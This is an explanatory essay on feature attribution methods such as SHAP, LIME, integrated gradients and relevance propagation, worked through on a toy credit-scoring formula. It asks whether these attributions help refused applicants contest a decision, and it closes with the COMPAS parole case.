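# Feature attribution: what it reveals about a model's decision, and whether it helps people contest one

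## Feature attributions and the right to contest a decision

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction by a machine learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. A bank that refuses a loan might use one to tell the applicant how much her income raised her credit score and how much her late payments lowered it. Well-known methods include SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions dozens from the past decade.

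Organisations now use machine learning models to make or support decisions about credit, hiring, welfare benefits and bail. The decision maker is the organisation that uses the model and answers for the decision, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Some decision subjects have a legal right to contest the outcome, notably under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and many scholars have expected explanations to help them do it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a loan applicant whom an algorithm has turned down. She cannot easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time, let alone prove that the system discriminates against her. Researchers disagree about how much feature attributions would help her with any of this.

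### From features to a refusal

A model, for present purposes, is a function that takes measured facts about a person and returns a number. Each of those facts is a feature: one input to the model, such as income or number of late payments. (People who study the inner workings of neural networks often use "feature" for a piece of information encoded inside the model, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. That is a different thing.)

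A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that when she applies. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe how lenders predict it instead. The lender collects features that correlate with repayment and trains a model to estimate from them the probability that a person will repay. It then picks a threshold and refuses everyone whose estimate falls below it. The lender chooses this threshold according to how much risk of error it will accept, since the data do not determine it. Raising the threshold means fewer loans to people who will default, but more refusals of people who would have repaid.

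A refusal can therefore be wrong because the lender's file contains false data, or because the model estimates the risk wrongly for applicants with a particular record. Even when the data is accurate and the estimate is sound, the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid, because a person's record doesn't determine whether they repay.

In older credit scoring, it was fairly easy to see how features produced a score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a conventional scorecard gives each category of a characteristic a fixed value, which reflects how common that category is among defaulters relative to everyone else. The lender multiplies these values by fitted weights and adds up the results. The drawback of this simplicity is that using 85 percent of one's available credit gets the same value in a fifteen-year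 file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. Newer models, such as gradient-boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees), let the effect of one feature depend on the others. They can fit borrowers better, but their scores can no longer be split neatly into points for each feature.

An invented loan shows the same difficulty on a scale that a reader can check by hand. The lender uses this formula:

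Score = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.4ab − 0.2c

Here a is income, b is length of credit history and c is late payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender approves loans at a score of 0.38 or more. The applicant has a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, so her score is

0.2 + 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.29

and the lender refuses her.

Three of the four terms are as simple as a scorecard. The awkward one is 0.4ab, which multiplies income by credit history. For this applicant, who has a short history, an extra 0.1 of income adds 0.038 to the score. For someone with the longest possible history, it would add 0.07. Real credit models have many more features and no formula that fits on one line, but they are awkward in the same way.

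### What the applicant might want

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve, which people often conflate in arguments about explanations.

The applicant may want to contest the refusal, that is, to argue that it was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. Suppose the late payments in her file belong to a stranger with a similar name. With c = 0, her score would be 0.39, and the lender would have approved her under its own rule. She is entitled to the loan without changing anything about her life.

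Or she may want recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a better decision next time, assuming the first one was correct. If the late payments are hers and nothing else changes, raising her income from 0.5 to 0.74 would bring her score to just over 0.38.

Justification is about whether the lender should use this model at all, including whether it is accurate and whether it is fair to reward a long credit history, which a young adult cannot have. These questions concern everyone the model scores, and one applicant's file isn't enough to answer them. Huang and Grote also distinguish justification from contestation by who bears the burden of proof. Developers and decision makers have to show that a model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

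Freiesleben and colleagues point out that seeking recourse and contesting a decision start from opposite presumptions. A person who seeks recourse trusts the decision and asks what to do about it, while a person who contests it thinks it may be mistaken and looks for evidence. People may confuse the two because both can end with the person getting a loan. Huang and Grote add that recourse presumes a cooperative relationship, but contesting presumes an adversarial one, since a decision maker may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. The two also call for different information, because advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as gaining another internship, and a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or age.

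Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision and evidence strong enough to overturn it, and they build their account on the weaker standard. A list of feature contributions that could never prove a refusal wrong might still give a reviewer reason to re-examine the case.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework and found no consensus on what contestability is, beyond agreement that it protects individuals. In their view, contesting a decision requires not only an explanation but also a way to object and a process for reviewing the decision. Huang and Grote's narrower definition concerns the information a person needs, so it better suits a question about explanations, though it doesn't address whether anyone will consider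 her objection.

### What an attribution divides

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give the bare definition: a feature attribution method is any mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. Random numbers would satisfy that, so researchers add further conditions. The one that matters most here is completeness, which requires the contributions to sum to the difference between two predictions:

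f(x) − f(x′) = sum of the contributions

In this equation, f is the model, x is the person's input and x′ is the reference, the input that the method compares with x (many papers call it the baseline). The reference might be a row of zeros, the average applicant or, with a small change to the equation, a sample of past applicants.

If the reference for the loan is a row of zeros, the formula gives 0.2 for the reference, and the contributions must add up to the remaining 0.09. Late payments contribute −0.10 and income on its own contributes 0.15. The last 0.04 comes from income and credit history together, and each method needs a rule for dividing it.

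This calculation does not use the threshold of 0.38. An attribution of this kind explains the score, and it relates to the refusal only through the choice of reference. (Her score is 0.09 above the reference and also 0.09 below the threshold, but this is a coincidence.) Credit analysts can make the attribution explain the refusal by choosing as references applicants who only just passed, a practice Sudjianto and Burakov describe. The contributions then add up to the difference between the refused applicant's score and that of someone the lender accepted.

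Writers often call methods of this sort "decompositional", a word with two meanings. The main one for feature attribution is splitting the output into a sum of contributions from the inputs, which is how Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use "decomposition" in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The other meaning comes from research on extracting readable rules from trained models, which *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) traces to work from 1995. There, a decompositional method explains a model from its internal structure, while a "pedagogical" method learns only from the model's inputs and outputs.

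A method can be decompositional in one sense but not the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method in Samek and colleagues' paper, is decompositional in both. It passes a neural network's output backwards layer by layer, using the network's weights to divide each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until the whole amount is assigned to the inputs. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, also splits the output into a sum, but it only needs to query the model, so a researcher on rule extraction would call it pedagogical. The distinction matters in practice to an outsider, who can't run a method that needs the model's weights unless the decision maker hands them over.

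### Arithmetic, response and cause

If the lender tells the applicant "late payments, −0.10", she could take this as a claim about the model's arithmetic, about how the model would respond to a change, or about causes in the world.

The arithmetic claim is that late payments account for −0.10 of the difference between her score and the reference score. This is true because −0.10 is the last term of the formula, and it would be true even if late payments had nothing to do with whether people repay. When features interact, as income and credit history do, the arithmetic claim also depends on the rule for dividing their joint effect on the score.

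A claim about response is about what the score would be if the feature had a different value. Samek and colleagues illustrate how this differs from a contribution with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An input's contribution is its weight times its value, whereas the model's sensitivity to that input depends on the weight alone. An applicant with no late payments would therefore get a contribution of 0 from that feature, even though her first late payment would lower her score as much as anyone else's. A contribution can also be positive when increasing the feature would lower the score. Against a reference person whose late payments stand at 0.8, the loan applicant's 0.5 contributes +0.06, although more late payments would still lower her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of methods, a positive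 contribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero contribution does not imply that the model ignores changes in the feature.

The claim about causes concerns the outcome that the model is trying to predict, such as whether this person would be more likely to repay if she had fewer late payments. *CAS* (2026), a paper that proposes a causal attribution score, compares the two kinds of explanation. SHAP and LIME explain the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. A causal explanation describes how much an intervention would change the real outcome among people with the same profile, without reference to the model's prediction.

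Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show how far a feature's SHAP importance can diverge from the effect of changing it. They built small artificial systems in which they knew every cause, and trained a model on data from each one. A feature that was itself a result of the outcome had high importance, but changing it had no effect on the outcome. Changing a feature that acted on the outcome entirely through another feature had a large effect, even though its importance was low. In lending, calls from a debt collector might predict default without causing it, while losing a job might cause default and yet have low importance in a model that already uses income. They chose these systems to make the two measures disagree, so the results show that the gap exists but give little indication of its size in real loan data.

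The word "causal" has different meanings in this literature. Flaxman and colleagues use it for an effect on the real outcome. Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as a change in the model's prediction when something outside the model alters a feature, which is closer to a claim about how the model responds. They also list three claims from published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its contribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. In their view, no standard method supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

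The loan example supports them on the second statement, since raising late payments by one unit would lower the score by 0.2, not 0.10. But their diagnosis is a little too pessimistic there. Anyone who can run the model can find out how it responds by changing the input, without a theory of the world. The applicant needs such a theory to know what would happen if she really earned more, because she might then also pay more of her bills on time, and both features would change together.

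The applicant's three possible aims depend on these claims to different degrees. For recourse, she needs to know how the model would respond and which changes in her life would alter which features. Justifying the decision requires evidence about the whole population. A lender that defends counting late payments, for example, must at least show that they reliably predict default.

Contesting the decision is the hardest use to classify. The −0.10 attributed to late payments is enough for her to find the right line of her file, where she may discover that the payments were a stranger's. To show that the mistake led to the refusal, she also has to know that her score without them would be 0.39. She can work this out by adding 0.10 back, because late payments enter this formula separately from the other features. She couldn't safely do the same with income or credit history. Setting income to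 zero would lower her score by 0.19 and setting history to zero would lower it by 0.04, but their two contributions must add up to 0.19. However a method divides that amount, at least one contribution will differ from the drop in the score when that feature is set to zero.

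## How the main methods calculate a feature's contribution

Suppose the lender explains its refusal by comparing the applicant with someone it approved, who has an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.5 and late payments of 0.1. The approved person scores 0.58 and the applicant scores 0.29, so a complete attribution has to account for a difference of −0.29. Her late payments value is 0.4 higher and the formula subtracts 0.2 per unit, so late payments contribute −0.08. The other −0.21 comes from income and credit history, and each method uses its own rule to divide their joint effect.

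### Shapley values

One approach is to change the approved applicant's features to the refused applicant's, one at a time, and record how the score changes. Changing income first lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.43, a drop of 0.15, and changing credit history next lowers it by another 0.06. If credit history is changed first, it accounts for a drop of 0.096 and income for only 0.114. In either order the drops add up to the full 0.21 difference between the two applicants' scores, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one order to the other.

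A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders. Three features have six possible orders. Income comes before credit history in half of them and after it in the rest, so its contribution is the average of −0.15 and −0.114, which is −0.132. By the same reasoning, credit history contributes −0.078. Late payments contribute −0.08 wherever they come in the order, and the three contributions sum to −0.29.

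Lloyd Shapley devised this calculation in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a game among its players. In general form, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference's values. The last bracket is therefore the change in the output when feature i joins S. The fraction in front of it is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

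Shapley also proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once. Sarpong and Commey state them as follows:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference. This is completeness under an older name.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination receive the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

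The loan example shows why only one attribution satisfies these conditions. Changing income alone moves the score by −0.15, and changing history alone moves it by −0.096. These add up to −0.246, but changing both moves the score by only −0.21, so the two changes together have a joint effect of +0.036. Linearity allows each of these three amounts to be attributed separately. Dummy and efficiency assign all of the −0.15 to income and all of the −0.096 to history. Symmetry splits the 0.036 equally, since it appears only when both features change. Adding 0.018 to each gives −0.132 for income and −0.078 for history, as before.

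The proof is sound, but its result is only as justified as the conditions it assumes. Splitting the 0.036 equally is a convention about fairness between features, so no experiment on the model could show it to be right or wrong.

### SHAP and its approximations

Researchers were already using Shapley's formula to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that, within this form, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the constant and the contributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a missing feature receives zero. Consistency means that if the lender changed its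 model so that income had a larger effect in every combination of features, income's contribution could not go down.

The Saabas method, an earlier way to explain individual predictions by decision trees, gives contributions that add up correctly. But *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that it must violate consistency because it does not average over all the orders in which features can be added. With this method, income's reported contribution could shrink even if a lender changed its model to make income matter more.

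Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, and the theorem gives no help with that decision. Most models cannot run with the income box left empty. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial set of features as the average prediction among people who share the known values. This is hard to estimate, so they offer two shortcuts. One assumes that the features are statistically independent and fills the gaps with values from a background sample of people. The other also assumes that the model is linear, and fills the gaps with average values. (When features are correlated the definition and the shortcuts can give different answers, and researchers disagree about which is right.)

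The other difficulty is that d features form 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, which is about a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Models with more features need an estimate, and the simplest method is to draw some orders at random and average over them. This estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks as the number of orders grows.

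KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It works by regression:

1. Draw combinations of features to count as present, and fill in the rest from the reference.
2. Run the model on each of these mixed inputs.
3. Weight each result by (d − 1) / [C × s × (d − s)], where s is the number of features present and C is the number of combinations of that size.
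4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, forcing it to match exactly when no features are present and when all are.

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values, if the regression covers every combination. The loan has six mixed inputs besides the two complete ones, and the formula gives each mixed input a weight of one third. The regression returns −0.132, −0.078 and −0.08. With hundreds of features, it can cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so the result has sampling error.

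SHAP values can be calculated exactly for tree-based models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents them as a replacement for the Saabas method. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of each tree's splits to avoid evaluating every combination of features. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 800,000 steps, while listing every combination of 100 features would take about 10³⁰ evaluations. This matters in credit because lenders' newer models are often gradient-boosted trees. Sarpong and Commey describe tabular data, the kind lenders hold, as SHAP's "strongest fit".

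### Gradients and integrated gradients

A different approach suits neural networks, because the procedure that trains them already calculates slopes. A model's gradient is its set of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan applicant, the slope for income is 0.3 + 0.4b, which is 0.38 at her credit history of 0.2. The slope for credit history is 0.4a, or 0.20, and for late payments it is −0.20.

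In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used slopes to explain image classifiers. Although a network is far from linear, a linear function approximates it for images very close to a given one, and the slopes are that function's weights. Their saliency map shows the size of the slope at each pixel, so it marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. They tested whether these pixels fall on the object by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition. The method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network was trained only on labels for whole images, not on object locations.

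Computing a saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network, so few explanations, if any, require less computation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that these maps tend to be noisy. They also discard the sign of each slope. In a credit decision, credit history and late payments would both appear as 0.20, even though more credit history helps the applicant and more late payments hurt her.

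A more serious problem with slopes is that they can be zero even for a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, if a lender's model stopped rewarding income above some ceiling, the gradient would give income no credit for a rich applicant's score.

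Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the slope all the way from the reference to the case. The method draws a straight line between the two inputs, averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies by the difference in that feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference x′ to 1 at the case x. Completeness follows from calculus because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends, just as adding up a car's speed over a journey gives the distance. This holds for any path, but a different path would divide the total differently among the features.

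On the line from the approved applicant to the refused one, credit history falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2, so the slope for income falls from 0.50 to 0.38. That slope averages 0.44, and multiplying it by the income difference of −0.3 gives income a contribution of −0.132. The slope for credit history averages 0.26, and multiplying it by the credit history difference, also −0.3, gives −0.078. Late payments again contribute −0.08.

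These figures match the Shapley values exactly. The Shapley value averages income's slope over two credit histories, the approved applicant's and hers, while integrated gradients averages it over every history in between. The loan formula's only interaction is a product of two features, so income's slope changes at a constant rate along the line and both averages are 0.44.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree on other kinds of interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, with zeros as the reference and values of 1 and 3 for the case. Integrated gradients credits the first feature with the whole output, because that feature is the smaller one at every point on the line from the reference to the case. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because neither raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and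 colleagues concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. A lender that judged applicants by the weaker of two qualities would face this choice.

Economists had used the integrated gradients formula since the 1970s to share the cost of a project among its users. The method's claim to uniqueness is less straightforward than Shapley's. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a defined class. These results are useful, but a user who wants a guarantee has to know which set of conditions it rests on.

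In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the contributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more points if they don't. In the loan example, using 20 points, one at the end of each step, gives contributions that sum to −0.288 instead of −0.29.

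This check catches calculation errors but not a poor choice of reference or path, because the total comes out right either way. Integrated gradients also works only on models with usable slopes. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so a lender with boosted trees can't use the method directly.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted an explanation for any classifier at all, including one whose slopes nobody can calculate. LIME runs the model on many variations of the case and fits a simple model to the results. In their version for text, each word is a feature that is either on or off:

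1. Switch off a random selection of the words, and repeat this to create thousands of variations.
2. Run the model on each variation and record its output.
3. Give each variation a weight that falls off exponentially with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only those words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

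Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is a variation, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the explanation short, on the reasoning that nobody can take in hundreds of coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Nobody could have seen this problem from the accuracy figure, and readers of LIME's output could recognize it only if they knew that these words have nothing to do with religion.

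For numerical features, such as income, a natural version of LIME samples applicants with slightly different values. If the samples are spread evenly around the refused applicant and each feature varies independently, the fitted slopes approach +0.38 for income, +0.20 for credit history and −0.20 for late payments. These values match the gradient, although LIME does not require access to the formula.

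However, income's slope depends on what we choose to count as "near". If the sampling drew credit histories centred on 0.5, perhaps because most people in the lender's files have longer histories than hers, the slope would be 0.50.

The on-and-off version of LIME gives different numbers again. In this example, "on" means the refused applicant's value and "off" means the approved applicant's, and we run the model on every combination. If the weighting is so broad that all combinations count equally, income's coefficient is −0.132, the same as its Shapley value. If it is so narrow that only the closest variations count, income's coefficient is −0.114 and the three coefficients sum to −0.254 instead of −0.29, so LIME is not complete in general. Lundberg and Lee make the same point about LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with the weights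 that restore completeness and consistency.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations of the input to explain one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took around ten minutes.

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same case can also give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More samples would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help where the model curves sharply close to the case, because no straight line fits well there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well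 the line fits and telling the user. A lender that uses LIME on its applicants should do this, since it already has the variations needed for the measurement. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class local explanation methods as heuristics, which give a usable answer but don't guarantee that it is the best one.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

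Where LIME ignores the inside of the model, layer-wise relevance propagation works through it neuron by neuron. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to show which pixels led a classifier to its decision. They call the amount that travels back through the network relevance, and each neuron divides its own among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

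R(i←k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

In this formula, R(k) is the relevance of neuron k, aᵢ is the activity of a neuron that feeds it, and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection between them. The sum covers all the neurons that feed k. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 received weighted inputs of 2 and −0.5, it would pass back 0.8 and −0.2, which still total 0.6. Because the total is conserved from layer to layer, the final contributions add up to the output.

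The rule produces extreme values when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If the inputs had been 2 and −1.99, the neuron would have passed back 120 and −119.4. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which limits these values but absorbs some relevance. The fixed amounts that networks add at each neuron also absorb some. The contributions may therefore add up to less than the output unless the user redistributes the missing relevance among the features.

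Bach and colleagues define their method as a set of constraints and acknowledge that many different rules satisfy them. Under one alternative rule, the user sets how much weight to give to positive and negative evidence. The method takes about as much computation as a gradient, which requires a single pass back through the network.

The method uses a reference implicitly, so the user never has to specify one. Bach and colleagues count the apparent lack of a reference as a difference from approaches that compare the case with a second input. But DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and Lundberg and Lee cite a finding that the two methods are equivalent when all the reference activities are zero.

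Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They hold that a method should give the same attributions for any two models that return the same output for every input, a condition they call implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this condition, but layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't. They show two small networks that compute the same function but for which it gives different attributions.

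The same thing can happen with the 0.04 of the loan score that comes from the product of income and credit history. One network might compute that product by adding logarithms, and relevance propagation would then give income 0.012 and history 0.028. Another might compute it as a difference between two squares, ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and each feature would receive 0.020. The two networks would score every applicant identically, but their explanations could differ only because of how an engineer chose to do the multiplication.

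Sarpong and Commey are more lenient, saying that the standard rules satisfy implementation invariance for particular families of networks, though specially designed rules can break it. The lender's explanation would still depend on details that don't affect anyone's score unless its network belongs to one of those families, which the lender would need to show.

### The same applicant against another reference

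All the loan figures so far, apart from the slopes and the relevance scores, depend on which approved applicant the lender uses for comparison. Suppose the lender picks another approved applicant, who has an income of 0.5, a credit history of 0.9 and late payments of 0.1, and scores 0.51. The difference to explain is now −0.22. Income contributes nothing, because both people earn the same. Credit history contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.14, and late payments contribute −0.08 as before.

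The main reason for the refused applicant's lower score is her income when she is compared with the first approved applicant, but her short credit history when she is compared with the second, and income is then no longer among the reasons. Her file and the model are the same in both comparisons. A lender that reported only the largest negative contribution would therefore give her a different reason in its letter depending on which approved applicant it compared her with.

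The table gives the contributions for both comparisons and for two others. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in every row.

| Reference | Its score | Income | Credit history | Late payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approved applicant (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.58 | −0.132 | −0.078 | −0.08 | −0.29 |
| Second approved applicant (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
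| Both approved applicants, results averaged | 0.545 | −0.066 | −0.109 | −0.08 | −0.255 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0.20 | +0.17 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

When the reference is a row of zeros, income counts most in her favour. The choice of reference also matters beyond this toy formula. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that switching integrated gradients from a zero reference to an average one can change the sign of most features' contributions, even with the same model and input.

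Averaging over a group of references reduces the dependence on any one person, and SHAP software commonly uses a background sample to do this, but the result still depends on which group is chosen. It also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison. Merging the two approved applicants into one average person (0.65, 0.7, 0.1) and then comparing gives −0.072, −0.115 and −0.08, which sum to −0.267 rather than −0.255. This discrepancy comes from Lundberg and Lee's second shortcut, which treats the model as linear.

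Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero output that conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Credit data has no equivalent, because an applicant with no income, no credit history and no late payments still has two facts against them and one in their favour. The lender would refuse this applicant too. Using an approved applicant as the reference at least makes the comparison relevant to the decision, but there is no mathematical reason to choose one approved applicant over another.

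The gradient at the refused applicant's values, or a LIME fit in an even neighbourhood around her, gives income a slope of +0.38 whichever approved applicant the lender compares her with, since neither calculation uses one. A slope describes how the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed, while a contribution is a feature's share of the difference between the model's outputs for her and for another applicant. Both are facts about the model, and a feature with a steep slope can still contribute nothing if the two applicants have the same value for it.

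In the second comparison, income contributes 0 to the difference between the applicants, yet raising hers to 0.74 would be enough for approval.

Multiplying a slope by a difference in the feature's value doesn't give the feature's contribution either. In the first comparison, her income slope of 0.38 times the income gap of −0.3 gives −0.114, but the Shapley value is −0.132. They differ because the slope is calculated at her own credit history, and income counts for more at the approved applicant's longer one. Gradient times input, a popular shortcut for neural networks, has the same weakness. It multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which amounts to a comparison with zeros. For the applicant it gives 0.19, 0.04 and −0.10. These sum to 0.13 instead of the true difference of 0.09, because the method counts twice the 0.04 that income and history produce together.

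### What an attribution has to report

None of these numbers means much unless the lender states how it was calculated. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy separates the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the case, the variations that count as nearby, and the rule for passing relevance through a network. SHAP depends most on the definition of absence, integrated gradients on the reference and the path, LIME on the variations, and relevance propagation on the rule. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices. The loan example supports this conclusion, since SHAP and integrated gradients agree on every comparison in the table, while SHAP results from one reference contradict those from another.

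One proposed checklist for studies that report attributions has ten items. A study should state the model and the exact output it explains, what counts as a feature, and the reference. It should also describe how it treats absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the size of any approximation error. As evidence, it should report whether scrambling the model's weights changes the attributions, how the attributions score on a test of accuracy or stability, and which known problems apply.

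The worked example is a credit model, a set of boosted trees that predicts default from 14 features. It uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 training records as the reference, and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. A lender could fit such a report on one page, and a technically trained reviewer could reproduce the attributions from it. But the report doesn't fully explain a refusal, because the training records include people whom the model would refuse. The contributions therefore compare an applicant's predicted risk with the average rather than with that of someone approved.

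Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist for authors and reviewers, and it has no official standing. It doesn't specify which reference a lender should use. They consider dependence on the reference a failure only when a researcher conceals the reference or presents the result as the single correct one. Otherwise, they think, using a different reference means asking a different question. That is a fair standard for a scientific paper, whose readers can ask for another comparison. But the lender could complete all ten items with the first approved applicant as the reference, then again with the second, and pass both times. The refused applicant would still receive whichever of the two accounts the lender chose to send, and only one would mention her income.

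## The case that attributions give people grounds to object

The lender's two possible accounts differ on income, but both show late payments with a contribution of −0.08. Suppose the applicant has never paid a bill late. She can't check the model, but she knows more about her own payments than the lender does, and either account, if given in full, would show her which line of her file to dispute.

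Her situation illustrates a general argument for explanations. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe a common belief that an explanation "forces the basis of decision-making into the open", where people can question it. Readers of an explanation still have to judge the rule it describes, and Selbst and Barocas think they usually do so by intuition, which may be common sense or expert knowledge. People have a great deal of experience beyond what is in a model's training data, and they can often recognise at once a pattern that makes no sense, once someone shows it to them. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who writes that when a model is not interpretable "it is not even possible to have the conversation" about whether its use is acceptable.

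Selbst and Barocas accept this argument for rules that are obviously bad, but doubt that it works for rules that are merely strange. How much an attribution helps the applicant depends on her objection. It could prompt her to say that a recorded fact is wrong, that a factor should not count, or that a factor counts in an implausible direction.

### A recorded fact is wrong

The applicant tells the lender that the late payments are a stranger's. The lender checks, corrects c to 0 and runs the model again. Her score rises from 0.29 to 0.39, so the lender approves the loan. She did not need to know the formula or question the lender's policy. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that when correcting false data would change the outcome, the decision maker's own standards oblige it to reverse the decision.

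If the notice had listed only the top factor, she might never have raised her successful objection about late payments. The top factor was income in the first comparison and credit history in the second, so she would have checked an income of 0.5 or a credit history of 0.2, both of which the lender had recorded correctly. The method uses whatever value is in the file, true or false, so there is no reason to expect errors at the top of the list.

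She doesn't need scores to find the error, because she could quickly check the three features in a copy of her file. Scores become more useful when a file has hundreds of entries, or when someone has found an error and needs to know whether it affected the decision.

Washington Monthly's *code of silence* (2017) describes how the parole board in New York State refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016, citing a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates risk. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but an evaluator had ticked "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have notable disciplinary issues. The company that sells COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so Rodríguez couldn't tell whether the tick had affected his score.

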